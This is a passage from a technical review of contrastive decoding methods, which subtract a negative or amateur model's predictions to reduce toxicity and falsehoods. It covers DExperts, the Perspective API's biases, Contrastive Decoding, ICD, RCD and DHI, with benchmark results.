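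Subtraction does not beat every method that scores the text for an attribute. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on comments from the same Jigsaw competition, but trained it to score the text so far rather than predict the next word. Their method tries each of the target model's 20 or 50 most probable tokens, scores the result, and adds a multiple of the score to the token's logit. At one of its moderate settings, 1.4 percent of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 2.1 percent for DExperts under the same version of Perspective.

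Deng and Raffel also report much better fluency, but their perplexities are hard to compare. Their table gives 11 for unsteered GPT-2, which Liu and colleagues had measured at 25, but keeps Liu and colleagues' figure of 32 for DExperts. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) offers firmer evidence because it varies α for DExperts and compares the whole trade-off curve between toxicity and fluency with that of a similar reward-based method, which did better. The paper's explanation is that a model trained to score toxicity can use its capacity for that, while an expert has to learn everything about how comments are written.

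### Perspective API as the judge

Deng and Raffel rescored the earlier methods in mid-2023, after Jigsaw had retrained Perspective, and the toxicity probabilities were lower than in 2021. GPT-2's fell from 0.520 to 0.257, GeDi's from 0.217 to 0.055, and DExperts' from 0.128 to 0.021. The order of the three stayed the same, but DExperts' probability went from about a quarter of GPT-2's to about a twelfth.

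Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found the same drift in the prompts. When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The toxicity score of "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. They also rescored the published output of several methods. GeDi and DExperts kept their relative positions, but the model trained further on non-toxic web text looked less toxic compared with the others. A new method scored today can therefore look better than an old one simply because the old one's score comes from an earlier paper.

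Jigsaw developed Perspective, the judge, and also published the comments on which Liu and colleagues trained their experts. Perspective was itself trained on online comments that people had annotated for toxicity. According to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), half of the first-stage training text for the 2022 model came from a private collection of messages, mostly from online forums. An expert trained on the annotators' idea of toxicity will score well with a judge trained on much the same idea, whether or not other readers would agree.

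*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes this as circular evaluation and names DExperts as an example. Human annotators supplied the training labels for DExperts, not Perspective as the paper states. However, Perspective scores did determine which web text the further-training baseline used and which prompts counted as non-toxic. The circularity probably affects the gap between GPT-2 and the steered models more than the ranking of DExperts and GeDi, since both learned from Jigsaw comments.

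Perspective's score has the base-rate problem too. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a calibrated probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call it uncalibrated, because Jigsaw adjusts it on a dataset that is half toxic. The two descriptions are compatible if the score is accurate only when half of all texts are toxic (π = 0.5). A score of 0.75 then means that the text is three times as likely to appear in toxic writing as in non-toxic writing. Such a text has a 25 percent chance of being toxic if 10 percent of texts are toxic, and about a 3 percent chance if 1 percent are.

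Steering makes toxic text rarer, so a larger share of the texts that Perspective still flags should be false alarms. Welbl and colleagues observed this when they reduced toxicity in a model with 1.4 billion parameters by filtering its training data, filtering its output and applying PPLM. Average human ratings improved along with the automatic scores. But after the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. If DExperts behaves the same way, its remaining toxicity is lower than the automatic figure, and small differences in score between strongly steered models mean little.

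Short continuations also cause errors. Welbl and colleagues point out that 20 tokens often give too little context to judge a text, and that cutting it at a fixed length can leave part of a harmless word that looks like an insult.

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat any of these measurements, because Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published a fixed record of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective. Switching to another judge does not necessarily remove the shared origin. In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tested the negative-expert-only version of DExperts as a baseline for newer models. Their main judge was Detoxify, an open classifier trained on comments from Jigsaw's competitions.

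### Dialect and identity terms

Some of the toxicity classifier's errors affect particular groups. An early version of Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers marked tweets in African-American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

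These errors also distort the evaluation of language models. Welbl and colleagues prompted their unfiltered model with tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English. Perspective classified at least one continuation as toxic for 72 percent of the African-American English prompts and 59 percent of the White-aligned English prompts. Human raters saw almost no difference, with average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30 percent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

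A model that learns from biased labels can also lose the ability to use the language of these groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested GeDi, PPLM and two other methods on GPT-2 Medium. They measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English and on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets. Increasing GeDi's strength raised this ratio to almost 400. PPLM roughly doubled perplexity on the non-toxic White-aligned tweets, but more than quadrupled it on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities.

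Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the general loss comes from training on comments and testing on tweets, but that applies to both dialects. Crowdworkers also noticed a difference when they compared continuations from the steered models with those from ordinary GPT-2. They preferred GeDi's for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African-American English as when it was in the other dialect.

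Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labels. Annotators who do not know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and words such as "gay" or "Muslim" occur often in toxic comments because abusive writers target those groups. A positive expert cannot remove this effect, because it cancels only what the toxic and non-toxic sets have in common, and the dialect and these words are more common in the toxic set. If "gay" is twice as probable under the negative expert as under the positive one, then at α = 2.0 its weight falls to a quarter, even in a friendly sentence. Xu and colleagues did not test DExperts, but they trained their methods on the same Jigsaw comments and expect the same bias from any technique that learns from such labels.

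## 2022 to 2023: Contrasting large and small models, and the limit on implausible tokens

An ordinary small language model can serve as the negative expert without anyone sorting its training text into good and bad. In *Contrastive Decoding*, the paper that named the method, Li and colleagues subtracted such a model, which they called the amateur, from a larger one in the same family, such as OPT-125M from OPT-13B. They wanted to keep long texts from becoming repetitive or drifting off topic.

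They expected small models to show the large model's faults more strongly, and they checked this on passages from Wikipedia. The large model gave repetitive machine-written text an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −3.20 for human-written text. The gap was even wider for the small model, so subtracting its log-probabilities from the large model's reversed the ranking, with human-written text scoring 0.62 per token and repetitive text 0.21.

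The score for each token is log p − log p⁻, where p⁻ now comes from the amateur. O'Brien and Lewis point out that the formula (1 + α)z − αz⁻ approaches this score as α grows without limit. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, however small both are.

### Two failures of the raw difference

A raw difference can give a bad token a high score (a false positive). In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the large model gives the correct next token, the year "1961", a probability of 0.1 and the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of only 3×10⁻⁹. But the small model gives "NetMessage" a probability of 8×10⁻¹⁴, so the token is roughly 40,000 times as probable under the large model and gets the highest score of all, 10.6.

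A good token can also get a low score (a false negative) when both models are confident in it. OPT splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score, the difference between the log probabilities, is only 0.0006, which is lower than the scores of many bad continuations.

The plausibility constraint fixes both problems, because the subtraction ranks only the tokens that pass a threshold set by κ. Li and colleagues set κ to 0.1 throughout, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to pass. "NetMessage" could pass only if the top token had a probability below 3×10⁻⁸, which is impossible with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. "Orn" is selected because it is the only candidate left. At κ = 0.1, any token with a probability above 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, is the only candidate, because the remaining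 9 percent is too little for another token to reach the threshold.

Without the constraint, the method produced gibberish. Perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. MAUVE, a measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01 out of 1.

### Why negative experts need the constraint too

The formula for negative experts weights each token by p × (p/p⁻)^α. The extra factor of p removes one of the two failures, because "Orn" keeps a weight of about 0.99 at any moderate α. "NetMessage" has a weight of about 0.0001 at α = 1, but above 4 at α = 2. It would then outrank every token on which the two models agree, since those tokens have a weight of p, which cannot exceed 1. DExperts used α = 2 and relied on its own shortlist to prevent this.

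Fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts may make the problem worse, because it lowers the probability of words that those texts never use. The constraint depends only on the target model's probabilities, so it protects against this with any negative expert. It adds one setting and no extra computation by either model. Zhang and colleagues adopted it for their model trained on false statements, and the main methods for reducing errors in image descriptions also use it.

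Like the shortlist in DExperts, the constraint can also stop a negative expert from removing the target model's confident mistakes. If the wrong answer about Derrick Rose had a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.45, no negative expert could remove it at κ = 0.1.

### What human raters preferred

Li and colleagues gave the models the first 32 words of a passage and generated 256 more tokens. Crowdworkers compared the results with text from nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95 percent. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won; the rest were ties.

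| Domain and large model | More coherent: contrastive / nucleus | More fluent: contrastive / nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GPT-2 XL | 71% / 20% | 55% / 37% |
| Wikipedia, OPT-13B | 56% / 24% | 42% / 38% |
| News, GPT-2 XL | 71% / 25% | 58% / 30% |
| News, OPT-13B | 59% / 20% | 52% / 36% |
| Stories, GPT-2 XL | 64% / 32% | 40% / 49% |
| Stories, OPT-13B | 62% / 28% | 45% / 26% |

The advantage in coherence is large and consistent, while the advantage in fluency is smaller and reverses for GPT-2 XL's stories. Part of the difference may come from comparing a search with random sampling, since Contrastive Decoding used beam search, which follows several partial texts at once and keeps those with the best scores. When Li and colleagues sampled from the contrastive scores instead, an automatic measure of coherence for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia fell only from 0.69 to 0.68, still above nucleus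 sampling's 0.57. But MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.85, slightly below nucleus sampling's 0.87.

*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared Contrastive Decoding with contrastive search, a method Su had helped to develop. Contrastive search uses only one model and penalises a candidate token if the model's internal representation of it closely resembles that of an earlier token. Four native speakers compared outputs from the two methods on 150 prompts, using GPT-2 XL. They preferred contrastive search in 65 to 68.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the domain, and Contrastive Decoding in 29.5 to 33 percent. If the only aim is to avoid repetition, a second model may be unnecessary.

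### How weak the subtracted model should be

Within the GPT-2 family, Li and colleagues got the best text by subtracting the smallest model from the largest. Subtracting an even weaker trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, worked less well, with a MAUVE score of only 0.73. A trigram model makes so many elementary errors that subtracting it mostly corrects mistakes the large model would never make.

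O'Brien and Lewis found a similar pattern in reasoning. They tested LLaMA-65B on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The prompts included worked solutions so the model would write out its steps. All the results in the table use greedy decoding, and those that involve subtraction use α = 0.5 and κ = 0.1.

| Model subtracted from LLaMA-65B | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, fully trained | 56.8% |
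| 7 billion, 10 percent of the way through training | 57.0% |
| 7 billion, 23 percent of the way through training | 56.8% |
| 7 billion, fully trained | 49.9% |
| LLaMA-65B itself, prompted with wrong solutions | 52.0% |

The two partly trained models have as many parameters as the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not determine whether an amateur helps. Putting wrong solutions in the prompt made a poor amateur because it did not lower accuracy enough. LLaMA-65B still solved 41.3 percent of the problems when prompted with wrong solutions, compared with 51.2 percent when prompted with correct ones.

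A useful negative expert should therefore make the same errors as the target model, but clearly more often, and otherwise predict text in much the same way. Li and colleagues describe an attempt to build one in an appendix. They let GPT-2 XL produce repetitive text by beam search, then tuned a small GPT-2 to imitate it by learning ten vectors placed in front of the input. Subtracting this model reduced repetition more than subtracting the ordinary small one did. For stories, the share of repeated four-token sequences fell from 1.25 to 0.27 percent. However, MAUVE was slightly lower in two of the three domains, and the rate at which raters found the text more coherent than nucleus-sampled text did not consistently rise.

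### Gains in reasoning and losses in recall

The gains on GSM8K held for all four sizes of LLaMA that O'Brien and Lewis tested. The largest gain was at 30 billion parameters, where the score rose from 35.3 to 43.1 percent. The amateur added only about 3 percent to the computation for LLaMA-65B. On MATH, a much harder set of problems, the score fell from 10.6 to 10.3 percent. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that subtraction amplifies what the large model has learned better than the small one, so it cannot help with problems far beyond both models. Without written-out steps in the prompt, GSM8K scores did not improve consistently either.

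They also classified the errors on 100 GSM8K problems by hand. Subtracting the small model reduced misunderstandings of the problem from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20, but it doubled arithmetic errors from 4 to 8. The sample is small, although a separate test on bare multiplication and subtraction problems also showed a slight loss. Both models give 7 a high probability as the answer to 3 + 4, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the correct answer's advantage, as it does with "unicorn".

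Contrastive decoding also reduced factual recall. Accuracy fell from 72.2 to 69.9 percent on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and from 60.0 to 57.8 percent on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. Zhang and colleagues later found that ordinary contrastive decoding also does poorly on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A small model may recall fewer facts than the large model without assigning higher probability to the large model's false answers.

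### Subtraction as extrapolation to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding by Extrapolating the Probabilities*, offer a more exact account of why subtracting a small model helps. Suppose that a token's logit follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The small and large models provide two points on the line. The formula (1 + α)z − αz⁻ equals z + α(z − z⁻), which extends the line past the large model. If the two models have s and s⁻ parameters, the result is the logit of a hypothetical model with

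s × (s/s⁻)^α

parameters. For LLaMA-65B and its amateur with 1.5 billion, this is about 430 billion parameters at α = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at α = 1. In O'Brien and Lewis's experiments, the GSM8K score was 56.8 percent at the first setting and only 44.6 percent at the second, well below the 51.0 percent of LLaMA-65B alone. A real model of 2.8 trillion parameters should not do worse than one of 65 billion, so the straight line cannot hold over that distance. The theorem also needs a finite α, so it does not cover Li and colleagues' original score.

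Chang and colleagues use the account to explain a failure they call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to "Bees", and even a tiny model answers correctly. The large model also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", while the tiny model gives it almost none. The logit for "Invertebrates" rises steeply from the tiny model to the large one, so the extended line puts "Invertebrates" first. The plausibility constraint does not prevent this error if "Invertebrates" is probable enough to pass.

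Their alternative fits a curve to the probabilities from several model sizes, so that an already high probability can level off instead of being overtaken. They then tune the amateur so that ordinary subtraction approximates the end of the curve. With Pythia, a family of open models, this method reached 68.5 percent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The large model scored 65.8 percent alone and 67.1 percent with ordinary contrastive decoding.

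With a negative expert, the formula still extends a line through two points, but the assumption that the two models differ mainly in size fails. If the negative expert is a fine-tuned copy of the target, s equals s⁻ and the hypothetical model is no larger than the target. The theory then predicts no improvement, although the subtraction may change the text a great deal. Chang and colleagues warn that when the training texts differ, subtraction reverses the amateur's biases. If the amateur mentions Biden more often than the large model does, the result will favour Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2021.

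They suggest replacing model size with the amount of toxic or false training data, but they did not test whether logits change linearly with that amount. The amount also cannot fall below zero. A target model that has seen little toxic text is already close to that limit, so extrapolation soon requires a negative amount. There is good evidence that larger models tend to be better, but no comparable evidence about models extrapolated below zero. The extrapolation account therefore gives no assurance that strongly subtracting a negative expert improves the text.

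### Did the contrast produce the gains?

The constraint changes the output by itself, so some of the gains may not come from the contrast. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested this in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, using models that answer questions about images. The methods they studied aim to stop a model from reporting objects that are not there by subtracting the same model's predictions on a degraded input, such as a noisy image. The main test, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a chair in the picture, and the correct answer is "Yes" for half of them.

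With greedy decoding, the constraint cannot change the answer by itself, because it never removes the most likely token. Visual contrastive decoding, which uses the noisy image, still raised the accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87.1 to 88.6 percent on one set of images. However, it also raised the share of "Yes" answers from only 39 percent to 46 percent. On another set, where "Yes" was already too common at 54 percent, the method raised the share to 63 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

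The noisy image made the model answer "No" more often, so subtracting the scores from that image pushed most answers towards "Yes", whether or not the object was present. Yin and colleagues got similar gains from adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and from changing the answer to "Yes" whenever the two options were close. The second method reached 89.6 percent on the first set of images.

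The constraint has a large effect on random sampling. In one example, LLaVA gave "No" a probability of 91.2 percent and "Yes" 8.8 percent. At κ = 0.1 the threshold is 9.12 percent, so the constraint removes "Yes" and sampling always picks "No", as greedy decoding would. To measure this effect, Yin and colleagues ran sampling with the constraint but without the subtraction. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on the GQA images. "Popular" questions ask about common objects that are absent from the picture, and "adversarial" questions ask about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

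| Decoding | Random objects | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 85.4% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 86.6% | 78.7% | 76.4% |

Across the three models Yin and colleagues tested, the constraint alone produced about 70 percent of visual contrastive decoding's average gain on these images, and more than the whole gain of either of the other two contrastive methods. They conclude that contrastive decoding does not reduce false reports of objects at all. The subtraction could explain the small remaining gain from visual contrastive decoding, but the shift towards "Yes" could account for some of it.

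Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether visual contrastive decoding shifts wrong answers more than correct ones. They took the questions that LLaVA had answered with "Yes" and ranked them by how strongly the method pushed them towards "No". A wrong "Yes" ranked above a correct one 52 percent of the time, which is hardly better than chance. They found that the model run on the degraded input still had much of the information about which objects were present, so the subtraction largely cancelled that information. Adding the same constant to every question's score reached 86.9 percent accuracy, more than any of the three contrastive methods they tested. When asked to describe pictures, three models mentioned fewer absent objects with plain greedy decoding than with either of the two contrastive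 methods used in that comparison.

The evidence from reasoning tasks suggests otherwise. O'Brien and Lewis's main gains on GSM8K come from comparing contrastive decoding with ordinary decoding, both greedy, so the constraint cannot explain them. Two years before Yin and colleagues, they also tested the constraint alone, sampling several solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. The constraint helped when there was only one solution, but the benefit disappeared as the number of solutions grew. With 20 solutions, the full method raised accuracy from 68 to 74 percent. A one-sided shift is also unlikely to explain the gains, because the answers are numbers and no single answer is right half the time.

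Neither set of experiments used a negative expert, but the same controls apply to one. For toxicity, the method is meant to cause a general shift towards civil language, so only the constraint needs a separate test. If the negative expert is trained on falsehoods, a general shift is also a problem, because subtraction could raise a truthfulness score just by making the target model hedge or decline to answer more often.

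## 2023 to 2026: Subtracting a model trained to state falsehoods

Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on false statements and subtracts it from the model that answers the user. Toxic comments are available in bulk on forums, but fluent false statements usually have to be written for the purpose, so the researchers had ChatGPT write them.

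### Teaching a model to state falsehoods

ICD takes three steps:

1. ChatGPT turns true statements into false ones that read just as well. For example, "ACL 2024 will be held in Bangkok", which is about a conference, becomes "ACL 2024 will be held in Singapore".
2. Fine-tuning on the false statements produces the negative expert. The loss is the usual one for next-token prediction, the sum of −log p⁻ over the tokens of each false answer.
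3. During generation, each token that passes the plausibility constraint gets the score β log p − log p⁻.

The target model in most of the experiments was Llama2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. To improve its answers to questions, Zhang and colleagues trained the negative expert on 10,000 false answers from HaluEval, a public collection that ChatGPT had produced from existing datasets. To improve the biographies it wrote, they used 3,500 Wikipedia biographies that ChatGPT had been told to rewrite, changing every fact except the person's identity.

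Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the negative expert from Llama2-7B-Base, not from the chat model. The base model is the version from before Meta trained Llama 2 to hold conversations and to be helpful and honest. The negative expert therefore differs from the chat model both in having learned falsehoods and in lacking the chat training, and either difference could improve the answers.

### The score on TruthfulQA

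*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and finance. The questions were meant for free-form answers, but most work on negative experts uses a multiple-choice version. In MC1, each question has one correct answer and four or five wrong ones (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*). The model never sees the options together. A program computes the log-probability of each answer after the question, and the model is right if the correct answer scores highest. MC2 uses questions with several correct answers and measures the share of the total probability that goes to them.

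| Target model | Model subtracted | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | none | 37.6 | 54.6 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | itself, prompted to give false information | 37.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Llama2-7B-Base, with no further training | 41.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | negative expert, 1.3 billion parameters | 43.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | negative expert, 7 billion parameters | 46.3 | 69.1 |
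| Llama2-13B-Chat | Llama2-7B-Chat (ordinary contrastive decoding) | 28.2 | 54.9 |

These scores come from 2023 models, but comparing the rows is still useful. Subtracting the 7-billion-parameter negative expert raised MC1 by 8.7 points. Subtracting the base model, without further training on false statements, raised it by 4.2 points, nearly half as much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chat training had made the model more truthful, and subtracting the base model amplifies the changes from that training.

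The gain was larger for bigger target models. Llama 2's chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all scored about 37.7 on their own. With a 7-billion-parameter negative expert, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models reached 48.5 and 51.0. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from another developer, rose from 39.1 to 58.5, close to the 59 that Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-4.

### Why multiple choice suits subtraction

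Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. Suppose a false answer has 5 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, and the true answer has 12 tokens with an average of −1.5. Their totals are −10 and −18, so the false answer ranks first even though the true answer is more probable per token. If the negative expert's totals are −9 and −20, subtracting them changes the scores to −1 and 2, and the true answer ranks first. Part of the improvement comes from cancelling the penalty for length, which subtracting almost any second language model would do.

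That cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary contrastive decoding also cancels the effect of length, yet it lowered MC1. The 13-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter chat models received the same honesty training, so the difference between them may contain little information about truth.

On TruthfulQA, Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 and the plausibility threshold to 0, which leaves the plain difference log p − log p⁻ with no constraint. Li and colleagues had got gibberish when they generated text this way, subtracting an ordinary small model. Multiple choice avoids this problem because the models only rank answers that people have already written. For the biographies, Zhang and colleagues used β = 2 (α = 1 in the notation used here) and κ = 0.1. The large gain and the small one therefore come from different versions of the method.

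### Smaller gains in biographies

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the factual accuracy of open-ended writing. The model writes biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT splits each biography into short factual statements and checks each one against text retrieved from Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports, excluding cases where the model produces no biography.

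| Model | People answered | Statements per biography | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat with ICD | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 50.5% | 42.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat minus Llama2-7B-Chat | 74.2% | 39.8 | 53.5 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat tuned on true biographies | 99.5% | 29.5 | 28.7 |

ICD raised the score by 2.5 points. Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate that the plain model would make about 620 false statements and 1,090 true ones when asked about 100 people, while ICD would make about 570 false and 1,120 true. The improvement is small, and it was measured on about 180 biographies with no margin of error reported.

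Zhang and colleagues point out that the 7-billion-parameter model with ICD beats the plain 70-billion-parameter one, but it does so only on precision. The larger model answered for half of the people, compared with about a third for the smaller one, and would make roughly 1,390 true statements per 100 people. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) argues for measuring correctness separately from the share of questions answered, and this comparison illustrates why.

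Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare 80 pairs of biographies. It rated the ICD version more factual in 32 pairs and the plain model's version more factual in 17, with 31 ties. The two versions were about equally fluent.

The last row of the table is a control that tests whether training directly on true text, which is simpler, works better than subtracting a model trained on falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,500 true biographies, and its score fell to 28.7. The model had learned to write a biography of almost anyone, including people it knew little about, and it made up what it didn't know. The plain base model, which also never declines, scored 23.6. The control shows that training on true text can teach a model to answer when it knows too little, but it doesn't test using a positive expert in the subtraction.

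### Does subtraction add knowledge?

In one example, ICD corrected the target model's birth year for the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov from 1904 to 1900. The target model must already have given 1900 enough probability to pass the plausibility constraint, and the subtraction then made it the top choice. If the target model gives the right answer almost no probability, the constraint removes it before the negative expert has any effect.

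Results on general tests fit this account. ICD lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, from 46.4 to 46.0, and raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 66.4 to 67.3. Zhang and colleagues present these figures as evidence that ICD does no harm, but the figures also show no broad gain in knowledge.

The harm from ICD may not always be negligible. *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Sheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICD lowered accuracy on the harder part of ARC from 54.8 to 49.8 percent. ICD did help on two sets of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 46.5 to 50.9 percent on TriviaQA and from 23.5 to 26.2 percent on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. Ordinary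 contrastive decoding reached 47.3 and 26.0 percent, so the false training data added almost nothing on Natural Questions.

### How much false text, and of what kind

Falsehoods written by ChatGPT may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama2-7B-Chat 1,000 questions based on Wikipedia and had human experts check the answers. The experts found 294 false answers, which the team used to train another negative expert.

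| Training data for the negative expert | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 37.6 | 54.6 |
| 294 real errors | 39.2 | 59.3 |
| 1,000 synthetic errors | 39.1 | 57.6 |
| 10,000 synthetic errors | 46.3 | 69.1 |

A real error seems to be worth more than three synthetic ones, but synthetic errors are far cheaper to produce, and training on 10,000 of them worked much better than training on either small set. Both small sets also did worse than subtracting the base model with no further training, which scored 41.8. If the experts trained on the small sets started from the base model, as the main one did, a little training on falsehoods made that model less useful as a negative expert.

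In experiments by Sheng and colleagues, ICD reached an MC1 of 41.7 when trained on 30,000 HaluEval examples of three kinds, and 46.3 when trained on the 10,000 question-and-answer examples alone. Zhang and colleagues had expected more data to help.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the training data should have the same format as the test, but the pattern disappeared when Sheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on other tests. Zhang and colleagues had trained negative experts on false answers, false dialogue and false summaries. On MC2, false answers scored 69.1, compared with 64.8 for dialogue and 63.7 for summaries. On MC1, the three were almost level, at 46.3, 46.2 and 45.2. In Sheng and colleagues' comparison, ICD scored lowest on exact match with the negative expert trained on false answers, on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, even though both tests consist of questions.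 The differences were under one point, so the format hardly mattered on these tests.

### Hard negative samples

A negative expert may learn only the obvious errors in its training set. Sheng and colleagues argue that it then misses falsehoods that are close to the truth. Their method, Regularized Contrastive Decoding (RCD), keeps ICD's false statements but makes each one harder to learn. During fine-tuning, every example goes through these steps:

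1. The program computes the gradient g of the false answer's log-probability with respect to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.
2. It moves the embeddings a distance ε in the opposite direction, by r = −εg/‖g‖, which is the small change that most reduces the probability of the false answer.
3. It trains the expert on the original and the altered input together, minimising ½[L(x, y) + L(x + r, y)], where L is the usual next-token loss, x is the input and y is the false answer.

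The "hard negative samples" in the paper's title are these altered inputs, which are shifted vectors rather than new false sentences. The expert has to keep preferring the false answer even when the input makes that answer less likely, so it should rely less on the exact wording of the training examples.

| Test, with Llama2-7B-Chat | Plain | ICD | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 37.6 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
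| FACTOR, news articles | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.0 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| FACTOR, expert questions | 66.1 | 68.6 | 78.8 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 46.5 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 23.5 | 26.2 | 26.6 |

FACTOR measures how often the model gives a true continuation of a text a higher probability than false ones. RCD's big improvements over ICD are on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR's expert questions, of which there are only 236. On the two tests in which the model writes a short answer, RCD improved on ICD by 0.3 points.

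The direction of the input shift matters. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the computed shift with a random one, the MC1 score fell to 38.3, well below ICD's, and accuracy on FACTOR's news articles fell to 55.9, below the plain model's.

However, the main comparison gives RCD an advantage. Sheng and colleagues tried four sets of training data and three values of ε, and reported the best result on each benchmark. RCD's best MC1 score came from training on false summaries. With false answers, the data used for ICD's score of 46.3, RCD scored 43.1. ICD also had fewer settings to choose from, because it has no ε.

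The strength of RCD's subtraction was also tuned. RCD scores a token as log p − λ log p⁻, and its TruthfulQA results use λ = 1.6, while ICD's use λ = 1. No value of α in the standard formula corresponds to a λ above 1. When both models give a token the same probability p, its weight is p^(−0.6), so less probable tokens get more weight. A token with a probability of 1 percent under both models would get about ten times the weight of one with 50 percent under both. This does no visible damage when the models only rank finished answers, but it would be a strange rule for generating text.

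The best evidence for RCD outside multiple choice comes from free answers to the TruthfulQA questions. Two fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. 68.1 percent of RCD's answers were judged true, compared with 62.9 percent of ICD's, and RCD's were slightly more informative. The two methods declined to answer about equally often, so RCD did not score higher by declining more often. Sheng and colleagues give no result for the plain model on this test, so the total effect of either method is unknown.

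### Training without false statements

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address narrow error patterns differently in *DHI* (Diverse Hallucination Induction). An expert trained to say "Singapore" learns one particular mistake, so DHI trains on true sentences and teaches the expert to avoid the correct answer, without specifying what to say instead.

Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city". The training rewards the expert for predicting every word except "Canberra", which it penalises. The loss, as Guo and colleagues describe it, is

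L = −Σ log p⁻(other tokens) + w Σ log p⁻(answer tokens),

where w sets the strength of the penalty. (The formula printed in the paper works out to a small positive reward for the answer tokens, which contradicts the description.) A change to the attention mask, which controls which earlier tokens the model can use, hides "Canberra" from the words after it. Otherwise, the penalty could disturb the predictions for the rest of the sentence.

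The answers in HaluEval are often only a word or two long. Penalising every token of such an answer made training collapse, so GPT-4o first expanded the correct answers into full sentences. 9,196 remained after filtering.

| Model subtracted from Llama2-7B-Chat | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 54.6 |
| DHI with w = 0 | 39.5 | 68.7 |
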